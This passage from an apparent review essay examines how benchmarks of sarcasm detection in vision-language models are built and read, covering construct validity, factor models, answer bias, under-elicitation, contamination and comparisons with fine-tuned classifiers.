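In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language-model benchmarks meet this standard. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for relevant keywords and had GPT-4o mini screen the 2,189 matches. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

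Of the papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These percentages depend on the experts' judgement. The experts' chance-corrected agreement on 46 papers reviewed twice was 0.52, about the same as that of the two *PragMatch* annotators.

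Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark designers:

- Define the ability.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
- Choose representative items.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Compare models statistically.
- Analyse the errors.
- Justify the benchmark's validity.

Definitions of sarcasm differ on whether it has to hurt someone. Most of the evaluations discussed here reuse posts from MMSD2.0, so they share any flaws in its labels. For subjective labels, the review recommends measuring how much people's labels vary, but MMSD2.0 has only one label per post, so it can't be used to measure this.

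Error analysis can also show that a test measures something other than the ability to recognise irony. Wu describes two posts that a trained classifier got wrong. One used a well-known meme face, and the other praised the "cooler weather", with a reading of 103°F below the text. A model that can recognise mock praise could still fail on the second post because it misread the number or did not know that 103°F is very hot. Two examples do not show how common such errors are, but counting the errors across a test would show how much of a low score comes from failures in reading and general knowledge.

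### Do sarcasm scores agree with one another?

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses two criteria from psychology to assess construct validity. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together, and discriminant validity means that those scores correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities. Two sarcasm tests that met only the first criterion might agree because both measure general ability.

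The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is a list of one model's scores on many tests, and *f* is a shorter list of underlying abilities, called factors. The table *L* gives the strength of the link between each test and each factor, and *e* is the error specific to each test. Two valid sarcasm tests should be strongly linked to the same factor, while an arithmetic test should be weakly linked to it.

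Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 text tasks. The tasks had little in common, yet the average correlation between two of them was 0.64. A standard factor model attributed 72% of the shared variation to a single factor that closely tracked model size. Kearns then built a second factor model in which size could influence the factors and the link between ability and score was S-shaped. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

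One of the 19 tasks, Snarks, tests sarcasm detection. It was most strongly linked to a factor it shared with a task on judging causes and one on humorous changes to names. Kearns also predicted the top fifth of Snarks scores from the other 18 tasks, with an average squared error of 0.53 on a transformed scale, compared with 3.26 when predicting from model size alone. Much of the difference between good and bad Snarks scores can therefore be predicted from tasks that do not test sarcasm. Snarks was the only sarcasm task, so these data cannot show whether scores on different sarcasm tests correlate.

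In Basnet and colleagues' zero-shot results on captioned photos, the rank correlation between seven models' accuracy on SarcNet and on MMSD2.0 is 0.67, about the same as between two arbitrary tasks in Kearns's data. With only seven models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.95.

A bias toward answering "yes" can also make scores agree, as results from *PragMatch* show. Mukhametsharip and colleagues tested four models on the main set and on the versions rebuilt from SarcNet and MMSD2.0's test split. The table shows zero-shot results for telling sarcastic captions from mismatched ones.

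| Model | Accuracy: main set | Test split | SarcNet | AUROC: main set | Test split | SarcNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.2% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 85.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Idefics2-8B | 53.5% | 56.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% | 77.3% | 82.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.9% | 62.6% | 59.5% | 66.9% | 88.8% | 81.7% |

LLaVA is the most accurate model on all three datasets, but Qwen2.5-VL has the highest AUROC on all three. LLaVA's lead in accuracy comes largely from its greater tendency to answer "yes", which persists across the datasets. It labelled between 63% and 91% of the sarcastic captions as sarcastic, while no other model exceeded 37% on any dataset.

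Qwen2.5-VL could also lead in AUROC for a reason other than recognizing sarcasm. All three sets contrast real posts with model-written descriptions, and the scores might agree because the sets share this flaw.

A better test would run several dozen open models on MMSD2.0, SarcNet and MMSD3.0, along with a general test of image understanding and a set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to sarcasm. If the sarcasm tests are valid, their AUROCs should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on the general test or the share of "yes" answers to the unrelated questions. None of the sarcasm evaluations discussed here includes this comparison.

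### Why failure and success need different defences

One bad result is not enough to show that a model cannot detect sarcasm, because that claim covers every reasonable way of using the model. The test may have brought out less ability than the model has, which is called under-elicitation. A model may also find the right labels by means other than detecting sarcasm, so a good score does not prove that it has this ability.

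| Score | Another possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An unsuitable prompt | Try several paraphrases |
| Low | A badly placed threshold | Report AUROC, or set the threshold on separate labelled posts |
| Low | A script that misreads replies | Check a sample by hand and count the unreadable replies |
| Low | Trouble with the answer format | Ask an easy question in the same format |
| High | A shortcut in the captions | Pair the same caption with two photos that need opposite answers |
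| High | Contamination | Use posts written after the model's training data ended |
| High | Learned labelling habits | Test on a dataset with different annotators |

Qwen2.5-VL is an example of under-elicitation, since it ranked the *PragMatch* captions well but nearly always answered "no". Repeating a question can also reveal under-elicitation. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the best scores came from answers that the models rarely gave, which showed that the models were able to do the tasks but were unlikely to.

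Fine-tuning is another check for under-elicitation, though its results are harder to interpret. Wu lists LLaVA-1.5-7B at 47.9% zero-shot on MMSD2.0, with a balanced accuracy of about 52%. After fine-tuning on the dataset, its accuracy was 85.2%. But the training set has 19,816 posts, enough to teach the model things it did not know, so the gain may not reflect an ability it already had. Training on a few dozen posts would be a better test, because so few examples could correct its answer format or decision threshold without teaching it much else.

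Some claims of failure don't need these defences. If a company runs LLaVA-1.5 with a fixed prompt and the model labels three quarters of all posts sarcastic, the company has enough evidence to stop using the model with that prompt.

### Contamination

A high score can also come from contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test items or close copies of them. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compares three popular image benchmarks with three public training sets. It counts an image as contaminated if a training set contains a very similar one, and an image-question pair if the training image's caption also reveals the answer. The highest rates were 84% for images and 33% for image-question pairs.

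*LMMs-Eval* (2024) covers more than 20 benchmarks and reports identical or similar images and similar questions in training data. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) reports contamination in both open and closed models. Some of it probably came from the text used to train the underlying language models before any training on images. This matters for sarcasm because a language model could have been trained on a tweet's text without its photo.

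Contamination is hard to detect from a model's behaviour. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained open models on benchmark items and found that existing detectors missed this contamination or gave inconsistent results. They instead alter the test items in a controlled way and check whether a model's performance carries over.

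Tests for contamination can also give false alarms. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) found an apparent sign of contamination in one medical benchmark. But a model without medical training showed the same sign, and they traced it to the order in which the benchmark's items were released. They found no sign of contamination in another benchmark, VQA-RAD, so not all public benchmarks are affected.

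The evidence for MMSD2.0 is indirect. Its tweets have been publicly available as a dataset since 2019, so the developers of all the models discussed here could have collected them. The original tweets also included hashtags such as #sarcasm, from which a model could have learned a post's label without seeing the dataset.

Several results suggest that the older models did not benefit much from contamination. Many of them scored no better than a constant answer would, and the models in *PragMatch* recognised more sarcasm in the test split than in the training split. LLaVA-1.5-7B, released in 2023, had a balanced accuracy of 50% to 52% on MMSD2.0 but 61% on MMSD3.0. At least one MMSD3.0 post is about an event from December 2024, so the model cannot have seen that post in training. These results do not rule out contamination in newer models. Comparing their accuracy on MMSD2.0 with their accuracy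 on similar but more recent tweets would be a more direct test.

### How claims about "open models" age

Five of the seven models that Basnet and colleagues evaluated in 2025 date from 2023: BLIP2, InstructBLIP, OpenFlamingo, LLaVA and Qwen-VL. Wan and colleagues report zero-shot results on MMSD3.0 for newer models. The table lists their average recall as balanced accuracy.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
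|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | Open | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 73.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Closed | 72.3% | 67.5% |
| Doubao-seed-2.0-pro | Closed | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open | 61.1% | 60.8% |

GLM-4.6V and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did about as well as the closed models and much better than LLaVA-1.5. GLM-4.6V scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, which is within the 3-point margin of error for 1,624 test posts. If the closed models count as succeeding at sarcasm detection, a general claim from 2025 that open models fail at it would be out of date.

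However, newer models are not always better. Qwen3-VL-8B is about two years newer than LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its accuracy is four points higher, but its balanced accuracy is slightly lower. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B was the best model in *PragMatch*. A claim about open models therefore needs to include their sizes as well as their release dates.

Comparing scores from different years can also exaggerate progress if the datasets differ. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 43% and 48% on MMSD2.0 and 61% on MMSD3.0. Comparing its MMSD2.0 score with GLM-4.6V's MMSD3.0 score would suggest a gain of at least 27 points, but the two models differ by only 14 points on MMSD3.0. Including one old model in each new evaluation reveals this kind of error.

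A single new model can overturn the claim that no open model can do a task, but later releases can't overturn the claim that at least one can.

### What the gap to fine-tuned systems contains

The figures below are all for MMSD2.0's test set.

| System | Input | Trained on MMSD2.0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image and caption | No | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Image and caption | No | 72.9% |
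| Qwen2-VL-72B | Image and caption | No | 78.5% |
| ViT | Image only | Yes | 72.0% |
| BERT | Caption only | Yes | 76.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image and caption | Yes | 85.2% |
| Guo and colleagues' classifier | Image and caption | Yes | 89.7% |

The best trained classifier beats GPT-5.4 by 17 points, but this gap does not measure how much better it detects sarcasm. ViT, a classifier given only the images, came within a point of GPT-5.4 even though it could not check whether a photo contradicted its caption. This is presumably because people who tag their posts as sarcastic tend to share certain kinds of picture. Classifiers can learn such regularities from the training data, while a prompted model has no access to them in advance.

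The best classifier may also rely on them. Guo and colleagues tested a version that combined image and caption features in a fixed way, without the parts that let them influence each other, and its accuracy was still 85.1%. Letting the features influence each other therefore added less than five points. The features came from CLIP, which already links images with text, so the simpler version may also have captured some of the relation between image and caption.

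Training also teaches a system the threshold that the dataset's labels use to separate sarcastic posts from sincere ones. GPT-5.4 seems to use a different threshold, since it called 45% of the "not sarcastic" posts sarcastic. Its *d*′ suggests that the best threshold would raise its accuracy to about 84%. If so, the difference in threshold accounts for roughly 11 points of the 17-point gap.

Testing a trained classifier on a second dataset helps to separate skill at the task from familiarity with the first dataset's conventions. Wan and colleagues trained their classifier on MMSD2.0, where its accuracy was 85.7%. On SarcNet's 666 test posts its accuracy was 66.4%, which gave it no clear advantage over the zero-shot scores of InstructBLIP (67%) and Gemma3 (66%) on a larger sample of SarcNet.

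Some of that drop comes from language, because SarcNet is partly Chinese and the training posts were in English. The classification threshold also matters. When Wan and colleagues trained the classifier on MMSD3.0 instead, its AUROC on SarcNet was 84.3% but its accuracy was only 67.4%. It ranked the posts fairly well, so it had learned something that applied to both datasets, but its threshold did not suit SarcNet.

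### Understanding and moderation

A claim that a model understands irony is about how it reaches its answers, which a label alone does not show. The most relevant evidence would come from the test suggested earlier, which pairs one caption with two photos, and from adding cues such as "lol", which often led even Qwen3-VL-32B to the wrong answer. Researchers can usually make a narrower, more defensible claim, such as "the model labelled as sarcastic 87% of the sarcastic captions and 14% of the mismatched ones".

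Whether a model is suitable for moderation depends on how common sarcasm is on the platform, because false alarms outnumber correct flags when sarcasm is rare. If GPT-5.4 kept its MMSD2.0 error rates on the platform imagined earlier, where 5% of posts are sarcastic, nine out of ten posts it flagged would be sincere.

Sarcasm also doesn't break most platforms' rules. A moderator needs to know whether a post that sounds hateful is mocking hatred, or whether a joke is an attack, and a sarcasm score doesn't show either. Wan and colleagues warn that predictions of sarcasm "should not directly determine high-stakes judgments of user intent". Better evidence would come from a trial in which one group of moderators decides real cases with the model's answer and another decides them without it. The platform could compare how often each group's decisions were overturned on appeal, and check whether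 the errors affected some languages or communities more than others. Such realistic tests are rare; fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

### Rewriting one published sentence

Basnet and colleagues write that "generic vision-language models struggle with the subtlety of sarcasm", but that instruction-tuned models such as Gemma3 and InstructBLIP stand out. The evidence does not support several parts of this claim.

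- **"Generic vision-language models"** suggests a broad class, but the study covered seven open models, most of them from 2023. The contrast with instruction-tuned models is also doubtful, because LLaVA is instruction-tuned too. The paper that introduced it is called *Visual instruction tuning*.
- **"Struggle"** suggests that the models tried to judge the posts and found it hard. Four of them scored about the same as a constant answer, so they may have given nearly the same answer to every post. A different prompt or threshold might have produced better results.
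- **"The subtlety of sarcasm"** suggests that subtle cases caused the errors. The study did not separate subtle posts from obvious ones, and its labels come partly from authors' hashtags.

A version that matches the evidence would be:

We asked seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, whether captioned photos were sarcastic, using one prompt wording and no examples. On 3,000 posts each from SarcNet and MMSD2.0, InstructBLIP and Gemma3 matched the labels 60% to 67% of the time, more often than a baseline that always gives the same answer. PaliGemma did slightly better than that baseline, and the other four models roughly matched it. These figures exclude replies that our script could not parse.

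An abstract has less room but could still say, "With one zero-shot prompt, only two of seven open models clearly beat a constant answer at labelling sarcastic posts."
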